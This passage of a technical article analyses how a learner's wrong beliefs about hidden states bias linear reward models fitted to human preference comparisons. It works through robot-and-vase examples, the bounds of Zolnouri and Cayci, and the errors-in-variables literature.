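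The reward bound uses the average belief error along each trajectory, so it requires a limit on that error for the particular histories in the dataset. Theorem 4.1 only limits the error averaged over many possible histories, and an unlucky run of alarms can push the error well above its expected value.

Corollary 4.7 supplies that limit. At each step, the proof splits the belief error into the value expected from the history so far and a surprise that averages zero. The recursion controls the expected part. Freedman's inequality, a standard result on sums of such surprises, makes it unlikely that they all push in the same direction. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error over T steps is at most

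2c/(1 − α) + [2/(1 − α)]·√(2cL/T) + [L/(T(1 − α))]·[4/3 + 2α/(1 − α)], where L = log(1/δ).

As T grows, only the first term remains, which is twice the upper bound from the theorem. The other two terms account for unlucky data.

The bound is loose for short trajectories. In the four-state example, with c = 0.022 and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives about 18 for a trajectory of 25 steps, which is uninformative because the belief error can never exceed 1. The result drops below 1 only at around a thousand steps, and approaches 0.37 as T increases further. The last term doesn't contain c, so the formula gives a positive number even for a perfect world model, where the two filters agree and the error is zero. For a whole dataset of N comparisons, L becomes log(2N/δ), which is where the logarithm of N in ε_b comes from.

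This chain uses no preference labels, so collecting a million more would leave a false-alarm rate of 20 percent unchanged. The labels do hold some information about the sensor, since the raters' answers reflect the correct beliefs. A program that fitted the world model and the reward together could try to use that information, but the two-phase procedure doesn't.

### A simulation of the filter

To check the pattern, Zolnouri and Cayci generated random worlds with 20 hidden states, 10 actions and 20 possible observations. They kept those whose α fell within chosen ranges below 1, then moved the parameters a set distance in a fixed direction to create the wrong model. Each history ran for 25 steps, using a fixed action sequence that was the worst case for stability. Both filters processed the same histories, and each curve averages 5 worlds with 50 histories each.

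The belief error rose from zero and then levelled off, as the recursion predicts. It levelled off at a higher value in worlds with a larger α and when the parameter error was larger. In a separate run with α between 0.25 and 0.40, the error at the last step grew roughly in proportion to the parameter error. The measured errors stayed below the theorem's bound throughout.

The experiment supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show how common the favourable case is, since it discarded worlds outside the chosen ranges. It also provides little evidence about how tight the bound is. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2025) gives a more general result on tightness. It bounds how far a wrong model can shift the distribution of the next belief, and the bound is proportional to the errors in the transition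 and observation probabilities. Its examples show that no general bound can shrink faster than those errors do.

### Worlds that the theorem leaves out

The condition on α excludes many ordinary situations. In the first vase example, a broken vase stays broken, so the two transition rows are (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 1), which overlap by 0.1. The sensor rows overlap by 0.3. Together these overlaps make α about 2.8, so the bound nearly triples at every step until it is useless. The same happens wherever the current state largely determines the next, as with a locked door or a deleted file. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be conservative in nearly deterministic worlds.

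An example from McDonald and Yüksel shows how much randomness the conditions require. In it, the state moves to a predictable position between −t and t, plus bell-curve noise. For the filter to forget its starting belief whatever the sensor, their condition requires the noise to have a standard deviation of about 1.5t. The corresponding threshold for a wrong model, an overlap of 0.75, would require about 3.1t, which would make the next state mostly noise.

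Zolnouri and Cayci show that κ_P and κ_Φ stay above a fixed positive value however many states and observations there are, provided the scores stay within a fixed range. But that value may be too small to bring α below 1. In a very large world, it guarantees a κ_P of 0.75 only if the most likely next state is at most about a third more likely than the least likely one. They recommend computing the overlaps from the actual probability tables, which gives a less pessimistic α.

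Zolnouri and Cayci also extend the theorem to world models in which neural networks compute the scores. The networks have two layers and m hidden units, and training must keep their weights close to their random starting values. A very wide network then behaves almost like a log-linear model with a fixed set of features, an approximation known as the neural tangent kernel. The recursion is the same except for an extra error per step that shrinks roughly as 1/√m, and α must again be below 1. The restriction on training excludes networks that learn substantially new features, and learning such features is much of what makes neural networks useful in practice. The method they analyse for learning the world model from incomplete data covers only the log-linear case.

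The theorem compares two filters on the same recorded history. This suits a fixed dataset of past trajectories, where the actions are the same whichever model the program uses. But when a robot acts on its beliefs, a wrong belief leads to a different action and therefore to different observations. Demirci and colleagues study this situation and bound the loss both for a controller that only plans with the wrong model and for one that also uses it to compute its beliefs. Their bounds assume that the controller already knows its cost function, so they don't cover a controller that must also learn the reward from people.

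## How wrong beliefs bias the reward, even with unlimited comparisons

Wrong beliefs affect the reward fit only through the feature difference φ̃, which the program computes from them. If an error moves 5 percent of the probability from one hidden state to another, the averaged features move by 5 percent of the gap between the two states' features. No feature vector is longer than B_r, so that gap is at most 2B_r. An average belief error of ε_b over T steps therefore moves a trajectory's total by at most 2TB_r·ε_b. Each comparison involves two trajectories, which gives Lemma F.23 of Zolnouri and Cayci:

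‖φ̃ − φ‖ ≤ 4TB_r·ε_b.

With ten steps and feature vectors of length at most 0.1, an average belief error of 5 percentage points can change a feature difference by up to 0.2. The feature difference itself has a length of at most 2.

The lemma covers the worst case, in which the errors in the two trajectories have opposite signs. Errors that are the same in both trajectories cancel when their features are subtracted. For example, a program that overestimates the probability of a broken vase by 10 percentage points throughout both trajectories still computes the right feature difference, so the error doesn't bias the reward it learns.

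### Why the misses stop cancelling

With correct features, the gradient at the true weights averages to zero because the predicted probabilities match the raters' actual frequencies. With φ̃ in place of φ, each comparison contributes [σ(φ̃·μ*) − y]·φ̃ to the gradient. The raters still pick the first trajectory with probability σ(φ·μ*), so the average contribution is

[σ(φ̃·μ*) − σ(φ·μ*)]·φ̃,

which is generally not zero. Zolnouri and Cayci point out in Remark G.1 that this rules out the usual proof, which relies on misses that average to zero. They apply the usual proof only to the gradient with correct features, and bound what is left over separately. Writing Δ for the feature error φ̃ − φ, the leftover for one comparison has two parts:

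[σ(φ̃·μ*) − σ(φ·μ*)]·φ + [σ(φ̃·μ*) − y]·Δ.

The first part is the shift in the predicted probability times the correct features. The slope of σ is at most 1/4, the true weight vector has norm at most r_μ, and φ has norm at most 2TB_r, so this part has norm at most ½TB_r·r_μ·‖Δ‖. The second part is the error in predicting the label times the feature error. The prediction error is at most 1 in absolute value, so this part has norm at most ‖Δ‖. The sum of the two parts therefore has norm at most (1 + ½TB_r·r_μ)·‖Δ‖.

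Averaging over more comparisons does not shrink this limit. As the number of comparisons N grows, the gradient with correct features goes to zero, and the average of the leftover term converges to its mean.

The upper bound on the second part is loose. The randomness in the labels averages out there too, leaving at most ¼r_μ·‖Δ‖². For small belief errors, this is far below ‖Δ‖, so most of the lasting gradient comes from the first part. These are all upper bounds, so the remaining terms could cancel across comparisons, but a worked example shows that they don't have to.

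### A sensor that the program trusts too much

Suppose each trajectory leaves the vase broken or whole with equal probability. A sensor then gives one reading, "damage" or "no damage", which is right 70 percent of the time. In the program's world model, the sensor is right 90 percent of the time. Damage is the only feature, and its true weight is −1. Every comparison pairs a trajectory read as "damage" with one read as "no damage".

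1. With the correct sensor model, the probability of damage is 70 percent after a damage reading and 30 percent after a no-damage reading. The true feature difference is 0.4.
2. With the learned model, the probabilities are 90 and 10 percent, so the program computes a difference of 0.8. (The lemma allows an error of 0.8 here, twice the actual 0.4, because it also covers features that take opposite signs in the two states.)
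3. The true reward difference is 0.4 in favour of the no-damage reading, so raters prefer that trajectory with probability σ(0.4), or about 60 percent.
4. The fit looks for a weight w that predicts 60 percent from a feature difference of 0.8. That requires −0.8w = 0.4, so w = −0.5.

The raters show a mild preference because the two options differ by only 40 points of risk. The program fits the same preference to an 80-point difference, so it infers half their true dislike of damage.

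At the true weight of −1, the gradient averages −0.073 however many comparisons there are. Its random variation around that average is about 0.39/√N for N comparisons, or 0.004 for 10,000. The average gradient is exactly zero at a weight of −0.5, so the learned weight converges to −0.5 as comparisons increase.

The example can meet every assumption of Zolnouri and Cayci. If a fresh coin toss decides at each step whether the vase is broken, their stability condition holds easily because old beliefs have no influence. A better proof could therefore tighten the belief term in their upper bound but not remove it. The bound is also very loose in this case. With a cap of 1 on the weight, the bound on the error is 7 or more even with unlimited comparisons, although the cap alone keeps the error below 2.

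When the program is slightly wrong about the sensor's reliability, the bias is roughly proportional to the error. If the program assumed 71 percent reliability, the weight would settle at about −0.95. Underestimating the reliability makes the weight too negative. If the program assumed 60 percent, the weight would settle at −2, and the robot would give up twice as much to avoid damage as people think is worthwhile.

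The sampling error in the learned weight is about 2.55/√N, which equals the bias of 0.5 at N = 26. Beyond that, the bias is larger. With the correct sensor model, the sampling error would be 5.1/√N, twice as large, because smaller feature differences give less information about the weight. The biased fit therefore has lower squared error up to roughly 78 comparisons.

The wrong weight can make the robot choose a bad plan. Suppose a plan is worth +0.7 for the rooms it cleans, which the program scores correctly, but is certain to break the vase. Doing nothing is worth 0. The plan's true value is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, so the robot should reject it. With the learned weight, the plan scores 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2, so the robot prefers it to doing nothing. The table shows how the chance of a correct rejection changes with the number of comparisons.

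| Comparisons | Sampling error of the learned weight | 95% confidence intervals that contain −1 | Robot rejects the plan (learned sensor model) | Robot rejects the plan (correct sensor model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | about half | 23% | 75% |
| 400 | 0.13 | 3% | 6% | 89% |
| 1,600 | 0.06 | almost none | 0.1% | 99% |

With the wrong sensor model, more comparisons make the right decision less likely. At 100 comparisons, the robot still correctly rejects the plan about a quarter of the time because sampling noise pushes the weight below −0.7. More data removes that noise, and the robot then accepts the plan almost every time.

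Validation on held-out comparisons does not reveal the problem, because the learned weight correctly predicts that 60 percent of raters will prefer the no-damage reading. The feature difference is twice its correct value and the weight is half its correct value, so the two errors cancel in every comparison of this kind. When the robot is certain that a plan causes damage, the feature is correct but the weight is still wrong, so the errors no longer cancel. Comparisons in which someone has checked the vase would expose the error, and a later section covers that remedy.

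Correcting the sensor model without refitting the reward would make the predictions worse. With the correct feature difference of 0.4 and the old weight of −0.5, the predicted preference falls to 55 percent. An engineer who judged the corrected sensor model by how well it predicts the labels might then reject it.

### Where the fit settles in general

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, gives the general theory. When the model is wrong, maximum likelihood converges to the parameter whose predictions are closest to the real frequencies, with closeness measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a share p of raters prefer the first trajectory and the model predicts q, the divergence is

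p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

It is zero when the prediction is exactly right and positive otherwise. For a whole dataset, one averages it over the comparisons.

Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) sketch the reason. As data accumulate, the average log-likelihood of any parameter converges to its expected value, which is a constant minus the divergence. Maximising the likelihood therefore amounts to minimising the divergence. The argument does not require the closest parameter to be the true one.

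In the damage example, the smallest possible divergence is zero, because a weight of −0.5 reproduces the raters' choices perfectly. With more varied comparisons, there may be no such weight. Suppose that in half the comparisons the sensor takes two independent readings of each vase, and the two agree. The correct probability of damage is 84.5 percent after two damage readings and 15.5 percent after two no-damage readings, but the learned model gives 98.8 and 1.2 percent. The true feature difference is therefore 0.69, while the learned model's is 0.98. These comparisons alone would lead to a weight of −0.71, whereas the single-reading comparisons alone lead to −0.5.

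Fitted to both kinds together, the weight settles at about −0.62.

| Kind of comparison | Raters who prefer "no damage" | Prediction at −0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| One reading per trajectory | 59.9% | 62.2% |
| Two readings per trajectory | 66.6% | 64.7% |

The limit now depends on the mixture of comparisons. Taking two readings more often would move the learned penalty towards −0.71, although people's dislike of damage has not changed. Two teams with the same faulty sensor model and the same raters could therefore learn different rewards from unlimited data if their mixtures differed.

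In this case the problem is detectable from the labels, because the model's predictions are off by about two percentage points in each group. But detecting it requires checking the two groups separately, and about 2,000 comparisons of each kind are needed before the gaps are twice the sampling error. The usual accuracy score, which counts how often the model ranks the preferred trajectory higher, does not show the problem. Every negative weight ranks the no-damage trajectory higher, so weights of −0.01 and −100 get the same score as −1.

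In White's theory, the random scatter around the limit still shrinks as 1/√N, but the standard formula for its size can be wrong when the model is wrong. Stanford's notes derive the usual replacement, the sandwich estimator. It gives a confidence interval of the right width around the closest parameter, but the interval is still centred on the wrong value.

The estimate converges to a single value only if one parameter is closer to the true distribution than all others. In a review of White's later monograph, the statistician Cosma Shalizi notes that some forms of misspecification prevent even this weaker kind of convergence. For independent comparisons with linear rewards, the loss is convex, so the limit is unique as long as the comparisons test every direction in parameter space.

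### The same bias in ordinary regression

Statisticians have long studied this problem under the name "errors in variables". In the simplest case, a researcher fits a straight line to predict an outcome from an input X, but has only a noisy measurement of X. If the noise is independent of X and averages to zero, the fitted slope converges to the true slope multiplied by

var(X) / (var(X) + var(noise)).

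This attenuation factor is always below 1, so the input appears to matter less than it does. Stefanski and Carroll (1985), in *Covariate Measurement Error in Logistic Regression*, studied the problem because of the Framingham Heart Study, which relates heart disease to risk factors such as blood pressure. In one group of middle-aged men, about a quarter of the variation in blood pressure readings arose because each man's readings fluctuated. That gives a factor of about 0.75, so a straight-line fit would understate the effect of blood pressure by about 25 percent.

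The attenuation factor does not depend on sample size. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024) shows this in a simulation with five noisy inputs, where the measured attenuation converged to its theoretical value at a 1/√N rate as the sample grew.

When the error is not just added noise, it multiplies the slope by the covariance of the true and measured inputs, divided by the variance of the measured input. If the order of the two trajectories in the damage example is random, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and the variance is 0.8² = 0.64. This gives 0.5, the same factor by which the weight shrank.

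Some studies of air pollution, like the damage example, compute their input from a model of the world. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* (Butland, Armstrong and colleagues, 2013) simulated studies of pollution and mortality that take local pollution levels from a computer model of the atmosphere. For nitrogen dioxide in cities, the model's daily values had an average correlation of 0.61 with readings from monitors. Using those values made the estimated effect on deaths 54 percent too small.

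Preference learning uses logistic regression, where the bias is harder to predict. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* cites Kuha's result that the attenuation factor still holds approximately if the measurement error is small or the input's effect is small to moderate. But Stefanski and Carroll found that the bias can reverse and make the coefficient too large when the outcome is very likely or very unlikely in most cases. In preference data, this means that nearly all raters agree on most comparisons.

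Stefanski and Carroll also ran a small simulation based on the Framingham data. The uncorrected fit was the least variable and most biased of the methods they tried. A correction was worthwhile with 600 people, because the bias outweighed the random error, but not in small samples. The damage example has the same trade-off, and the bias starts to outweigh the random error at about 78 comparisons.

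*Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a two-step procedure close to the one used in reward learning, in which a machine-learning model estimates a hidden variable and a regression then treats the estimates as data. The paper shows that the resulting confidence intervals have the right width but the wrong centre. In one application, a highly accurate language-model classifier labelled job advertisements as remote or not, and a regression related the labels to wages. For most occupations, the uncorrected estimate fell outside the corrected confidence interval.

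Their analysis also explains why this problem gets worse with more comparisons. The two-step procedure is valid only if the measurement error becomes negligible compared with the sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√N. A larger dataset therefore requires a more accurate first-stage model. In the damage example with 10,000 comparisons, assuming 71 percent reliability instead of 70 percent produces a bias as large as the sampling error.

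### Errors that spread to other weights

A belief error about one feature can also bias the weight of another feature that the program measures perfectly. Stefanski and Carroll give a medical example. Suppose a study compares two treatment groups and adjusts for blood pressure, which it measures with error. If the groups differ in their true blood pressure, the estimated treatment effect is biased, even though the study records exactly who received which treatment.

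For the office robot, suppose cleaning an extra room requires driving fast. In reality, speed does not affect the vase, but the world model predicts that fast driving raises the probability of breakage by 20 percentage points. The true weights are +1 for a room and −1 for a broken vase. When two trajectories differ by one room, the correct feature difference is (1, 0), but the program computes (1, 0.2). Raters prefer the extra room 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.

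Suppose other comparisons, in which the damage is obvious, have already set the damage weight correctly at −1. The room weight w must then satisfy w − 0.2 = 1, so w = 1.2. The program counted every room correctly, but it overvalues rooms by 20 percent because it interprets the raters' indifference to a non-existent risk as a stronger preference for clean rooms. This error could later lead the robot to accept real damage in exchange for a clean room.

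### Experiments with simulated raters

Zolnouri and Cayci tested the reward fit separately from the belief filter. They generated correct features for pairs of ten-step trajectories, then altered the features to match average belief errors between 0.05 and 0.30. They generated labels from the correct features but fit the reward using the altered ones, with 10 to 50,000 comparisons. The median error over 100 runs fell as the number of comparisons grew, and was generally higher when the belief error was higher.

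This second finding is harder to interpret because their error measure includes the regularisation constant ζ, which they raised together with the belief error. The same mistake in the weights can therefore count up to about 2.7 times as much at a belief error of 0.30 as at 0.05. When they plotted the ordinary distance between the learned and true weights, the overall pattern was similar, but the curves for different belief errors sometimes crossed. The experiment is consistent with a lasting bias, but the damage example is stronger evidence because we can calculate the limit exactly in that case.

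*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) studies what happens when the reward model lacks information that the labels depend on. In one task, a simulated robot arm feeds a person with a spoon. The trained robot succeeded 97 percent of the time when the reward model had all the relevant features, but only 4 percent of the time when the researchers hid the information about the food. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

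A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time even though it could not see the food either, so the missing information did not make the task impossible. The failure came from the learned reward, which gave too much weight to the distance between spoon and mouth and to irrelevant details such as joint angles. This fault is more extreme than a miscalibrated belief filter because the reward model had no estimate of the food's position.

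The same paper gives more evidence that held-out accuracy is a poor guide. Tien and colleagues trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for three tasks, this time with all the necessary information available.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
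| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The cause here was different, because the reward models had learned patterns that held in the training trajectories but failed when the robot began to optimise. In the feeding task, for example, nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, and the learned reward favoured moving the spoon further in the same direction, even past the head. Better coverage in the training trajectories might fix that. As with a wrong sensor model, though, the reward model predicts new comparisons of the same kind well but fails on the behaviour the robot ends up choosing.

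For the scratching task, neither more comparisons nor a larger network solved the problem. Performance improved sharply when the researchers added a single feature recording whether the robot had scratched the itch.

### When wrong beliefs do little harm

Because the loss is convex, the fit converges to the true weights if and only if the gradient at those weights, [σ(φ̃·μ*) − σ(φ·μ*)]·φ̃, averages to zero over the comparisons. Some belief errors meet this condition, and some that don't still leave the robot's choices unchanged.

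The error is harmless if it rescales every weight equally. If the program's feature differences are all twice as large as they should be, the learned weights are all half their true size, and the ranking of options doesn't change. In the damage example, the plan's value for cleaned rooms would be halved from 0.7 to 0.35, along with the damage weight. The plan would score 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15, and the robot would correctly reject it. The original example went wrong because only the damage weight was on the wrong scale.

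Wrong beliefs can rescale every feature difference by the same factor when all the features depend on the same hidden fact. For example, if a single sensor reading determines everything the program knows about two trajectories, overconfidence in that reading stretches every difference equally. This no longer holds if the program also observes some features directly, such as the number of rooms. Even a uniform rescaling matters if training combines the learned reward with a penalty of fixed size, because halving the reward doubles the penalty's relative weight.

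Beliefs can also be imprecise without being systematically wrong. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* distinguishes classical error, where measured values scatter around the true value, from Berkson error, where true values scatter around the measured one. Berkson error arises, for example, when researchers assign everyone in a district the district's average exposure. Butland and colleagues note that this error does not bias the slope of a simple linear regression, provided the averages are exact.

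The equivalent in reward learning is a belief that is coarse but calibrated. Suppose half of the robots have a sensor that is right 90 percent of the time and the other half have one that is right 70 percent of the time. The program has no record of which robot has which sensor, so it uses 80 percent for all of them. It computes a feature difference of 0.6, when the correct value is 0.8 for the better sensor and 0.4 for the worse one. The raters, who know which sensor each robot has, prefer the no-damage reading 69 percent of the time with the better sensor and 60 percent with the worse one, or 64.4 percent overall. The weight that predicts 64.4 percent from a difference of 0.6 is −0.99, almost exactly the true value.

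Now suppose that every sensor is right 70 percent of the time and the program still uses 80 percent. The beliefs are still off by 10 points in every trajectory, so ε_b is unchanged, but now all the errors go in the same direction, and the weight settles at −0.67. A belief error of 0.1 thus produces a bias of 1 percent in the first case and 33 percent in the second. The bound of Zolnouri and Cayci is the same in both cases because it depends only on the size of the belief error.

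A filter can ignore some of the evidence and still be calibrated if it uses correct probabilities for the rest, but it usually isn't calibrated if it uses the wrong figure for the sensor's reliability. A crude world model with calibrated uncertainty can therefore be better for reward learning than a detailed but overconfident one, even if the detailed model's beliefs are closer to the correct ones on average.

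Calibration does less to keep the fit accurate when the stakes are high. In the example with two kinds of sensor, suppose the true damage weight is −10 instead of −1. Raters then prefer the no-damage reading 99.97 percent of the time with the good sensor and 98.2 percent with the poor one. The average is 99.1 percent, and the fitted weight is −7.8. Because σ flattens near certainty, the good sensor's extra reliability hardly raises the average, so the program underestimates how much people care about damage. Butland and colleagues cite a simulation study suggesting that Berkson error in logistic regression may also push a coefficient the other way when the scatter of the true values grows with the measured value.

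## The regularisation term and when it persists

The damage example had one feature, and every comparison tested it. With several features, the comparisons may give no information about some combination of weights. The third term in Zolnouri and Cayci's bound, 2r_μ√ζ, comes from how their proof handles that case.

Suppose again that one option in every pair has one more clean room and one more broken vase than the other. Every feature difference is then (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the covariance matrix is

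Σ = [ 1 1 ; 1 1 ].

This matrix has the value 2 in the direction where both weights rise together, and 0 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. The 0 makes the matrix singular, meaning it has no inverse. The proof needs an inverse because it divides the gradient in each direction by the amount of variation the comparisons contain there. Adding a positive constant ζ to each diagonal entry changes the two values to 2 + ζ and ζ, so the matrix has an inverse.

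### Deriving the term

Let v = μ̃ − μ* be the error in the weights and Σ̃ the covariance of the learner's feature differences. The theorem measures this error by x, the norm of v weighted by the matrix Σ̃ + ζI. G is the norm of the gradient at the true weights, weighted by the inverse of that matrix.

1. The curvature argument from the case of exact features gives (ρ/2)·‖v‖²_Σ̃ ≤ G·x. The left side uses the norm without ζ, and the right side uses the norm with it.
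2. The two norms differ by a simple amount: ‖v‖²_Σ̃ = x² − ζ‖v‖².
3. Both weight vectors have length at most r_μ, so they are at most 2r_μ apart, and ζ‖v‖² is at most 4r_μ²ζ. Substituting this gives (ρ/2)·x² ≤ G·x + 2ρr_μ²ζ.
4. Solving the quadratic inequality gives x ≤ 2G/ρ + 2r_μ√ζ.

The statistical error and the belief-induced bias are both inside G. The last term would remain even if G were zero.

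The error can be nearly as large as this term. In the example, the labels determine only the sum of the two weights, which is −1. The true weights are (1, −2), a vector of length √5. If r_μ is also √5, the fit may return (−2, 1), which predicts every label just as well. The error is then (−3, 3), with length 4.24, so x is 4.24√ζ, while the term is 4.47√ζ.

### How a ridge penalty differs

Zolnouri and Cayci's learning program minimises the ordinary loss over all weight vectors no longer than r_μ. Despite the name "regularisation", it does not pull the weights towards zero. The minimisation does not involve ζ, so changing ζ alters the error measure in the theorem but not the learned weights.

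If the true weights are close to the cap r_μ, sampling noise can push the estimate inwards freely but outwards only as far as the cap. *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) finds that maximum likelihood with a cap underestimates large true values in finite samples. The estimator is still consistent, meaning it converges to the true values as data accumulate.

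A ridge penalty pulls the weights towards zero by adding a multiple of the squared length of the weight vector to the loss. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) explains that this is useful because the data can still indicate that one player is stronger, but a finite sample can no longer produce an infinite estimated gap in ability.

The pull is easy to calculate for one weight. Suppose the two options differ by one clean room, the true weight is 1, and exactly 73.1 percent of raters prefer the extra room. Adding (λ/2)·w² to the average loss moves the minimum to the weight w that satisfies

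σ(w) − σ(1) + λw = 0.

With λ = 0.1, the solution is 0.68, and the fitted model makes a biased prediction that 66 percent of raters will prefer the extra room. Whether the bias persists depends on how the programmer sets the penalty. Adding a fixed penalty to the average loss leaves the same bias however many comparisons are collected, but if the fixed penalty is added to the summed loss, the penalty per comparison shrinks as 1/N.

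| Comparisons | Weight with λ = 0.1 on the average loss | Weight with λ = 10 on the summed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.995 |

Neither version adds information missing from the comparisons. If the labels determine only that two weights add to −1, a very small ridge penalty selects the shortest vector with that sum, (−0.5, −0.5). This makes the answer unique, but a robot trained on it would avoid cleaning rooms.

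### With exact beliefs, ζ can shrink

Zhu and colleagues use the same device in the fully visible case, where they call the constant λ (it is not a ridge penalty there either). Their bound holds for any positive λ, so they can choose it after seeing how many comparisons there are. If the covariance matrix is invertible, λ can be zero. Otherwise, they suggest

λ = (d + log(1/δ)) / (B²γ²N),

where B is the cap on the weights. This makes λB² equal to the squared statistical error, so the whole bound is only √2 times as large as the statistical part alone. It still shrinks as 1/√N.

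Sometimes λ can be zero even though the matrix is singular. For example, if every chess player has a separate rating, adding 100 points to all of them changes no prediction, so the matrix always has one direction with no variation. Requiring the ratings to add up to zero excludes that direction, but this works only if matches link all the players.

If the comparisons don't test a direction that matters, shrinking λ lowers the bound without improving the learned weights, because errors in that direction count for less and less in the norm.

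Zolnouri and Cayci likewise allow any positive ζ if the belief error is exactly zero. Their statistical term contains the logarithm of 1/ζ, so letting ζ shrink as 1/N introduces a factor that grows very slowly with N. The regularisation term then disappears as comparisons accumulate.

### Why belief error stops ζ from shrinking

When the learner's beliefs are wrong, the proof involves two covariance matrices. It bounds the sampling noise using Σ, which comes from the correct feature differences, but the theorem measures the error using Σ̃, which comes from the learner's feature differences. To combine the two results, the proof must show that Σ̃ + ζI, where I is the identity matrix, is not much smaller than Σ + ζI in any direction.

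Belief error can make Σ̃ much smaller than Σ. In the damage example, the correct feature difference is 0.4, so Σ is 0.16. If the learner modelled the sensor as right only 50 percent of the time, it would ignore every reading and compute a feature difference of 0. Σ̃ would then be 0, even though the raters' answers contain information about the weight. A large enough ζ keeps the two sums comparable.

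The amount needed follows from the bound on the feature error. Writing Δ for φ̃ − φ, one comparison changes the covariance by φΔᵀ + Δφᵀ + ΔΔᵀ, where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Since φ has length at most 2TB_r and Δ at most 4TB_r·ε_b, the change is at most

2·(2TB_r)(4TB_r·ε_b) + (4TB_r·ε_b)² = 16T²B_r²·ε_b(1 + ε_b).

The proof requires ζ to exceed this, so Zolnouri and Cayci set ζ to c_ζ times the right-hand side, for some c_ζ above 1. Converting between the matrices multiplies the statistical term by √(c_ζ/(c_ζ − 1)), so a smaller ζ makes that term larger. The factor is 1.4 for c_ζ = 2 and 4.6 for c_ζ = 1.05, the value in their simulation.

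Collecting more comparisons does not reduce this ζ. The guaranteed value of ε_b is positive even for a perfect world model, so a programmer can let ζ shrink only if they know independently that the beliefs are exact.

### One cause for both lasting terms

The belief term is proportional to ε_b/√ζ and the regularisation term to √ζ. Since ζ is roughly proportional to ε_b when ε_b is small, both terms scale as √ε_b. Reducing the belief error by a factor of 100 therefore reduces each term by a factor of about 10. Choosing ζ freely would not improve the rate, because the sum C₁·ε_b/√ζ + C₂·√ζ is smallest when ζ = C₁·ε_b/C₂, where it equals 2√(C₁C₂·ε_b).

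The two terms are therefore not separate obstacles, since a better world model reduces both.

The √ε_b rate applies only to the theorem's own measure of error, which changes with ζ. Converting that measure into the ordinary distance between the learned and true weights can require dividing by √ζ. The regularisation term then becomes 2r_μ, the largest distance that the cap allows. Corollary G.5 of Zolnouri and Cayci uses this conversion to bound the error in the long-run reward that the learner predicts for a fixed policy, so its bound is never better than the one that follows from the cap alone. If the comparisons test every direction well, one can instead divide by the square root of the smallest variance in Σ̃, and the resulting bound is informative for small ε_b.

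The rate is also pessimistic in simple cases. In the damage example, assuming a sensor reliability of 71 percent instead of the correct 70 gives a bias of about 0.05, and assuming 70.1 percent gives about 0.005. The bias falls tenfold when the belief error falls tenfold, whereas under a square-root rate it would fall only by a factor of 3.2.

A different split of the gradient gives the faster rate in general and removes the need for a large ζ. Each comparison's contribution at the true weights is

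[σ(φ̃·μ*) − y]·φ̃ = [σ(φ·μ*) − y]·φ̃ + [σ(φ̃·μ*) − σ(φ·μ*)]·φ̃.

The first part is noise. Raters choose the first trajectory with probability σ(φ·μ*), so the bracket averages to zero for any given pair of histories. The histories and the world model determine φ̃, so φ̃ does not depend on the label if the world model comes from separate data. The noise bound of Zhu and colleagues then applies directly with Σ̃ and any positive ζ, and the proof no longer has to compare two covariance matrices.

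The second part contains the bias. The slope of σ is at most 1/4, so its bracket is at most ¼·r_μ·4TB_r·ε_b = TB_r·r_μ·ε_b. Averaging the bracket times φ̃ over the comparisons, and measuring the result with the inverse of Σ̃ + ζI, cannot give more than this same limit, whatever ζ is. Letting ζ shrink as 1/N and leaving out constants and logarithms gives

‖μ̃ − μ*‖_Σ̃ ≲ √d / (ρ√N) + T·B_r·r_μ·ε_b / ρ.

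With unlimited data, only the belief term remains, and it is proportional to ε_b. The regularisation term therefore persists in the published theorem only because of how that theorem was proved, but the belief-induced bias is real, as the damage example shows.

The difference affects how many comparisons are worth collecting. Zolnouri and Cayci calculate that the statistical term falls to the size of the lasting terms when N is on the order of 1/ε_b. If the bias is proportional to ε_b, this happens at around 1/ε_b² comparisons instead. Halving the belief error then quadruples the number of comparisons worth collecting, rather than doubling it as it would under the published bound.

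### Can a better proof remove every constant?

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object to earlier bounds that contain "non-zero constants independent of sample size". For both linear and nonlinear rewards, they prove a bound that goes to zero when the data are unlimited and suitable.

Chen and colleagues correctly point out that, for linear rewards, the bound of Zhu and colleagues does not go to zero if λ stays fixed, but Zhu and colleagues already let λ shrink. The objection has more force for nonlinear rewards, where the bound keeps a constant term even with λ = 0. This term comes from the reward function's second derivatives, which are multiplied, for each comparison, by the gap between the predicted probability and the rater's actual answer. Zhu and colleagues bound the average of these products by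 the largest possible value. Chen and colleagues instead use the fact that the gaps average to zero, so this part of the bound shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

The result is a quadratic inequality that holds when the error is either below a small value that shrinks as 1/√N or above a large one. The theorem excludes the second case by requiring a sufficiently tight cap on the parameters and a minimum number of comparisons.

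It also requires α, the smallest variance in any direction of parameter space, to be positive (this α is unrelated to the one in the filter bound). For nonlinear rewards, this is the variance of the gradient of the reward difference at the true parameters. Many neural networks don't meet this condition. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights changes no reward. Comparisons therefore provide no information about that direction of parameter space, so α is zero however much data there is.

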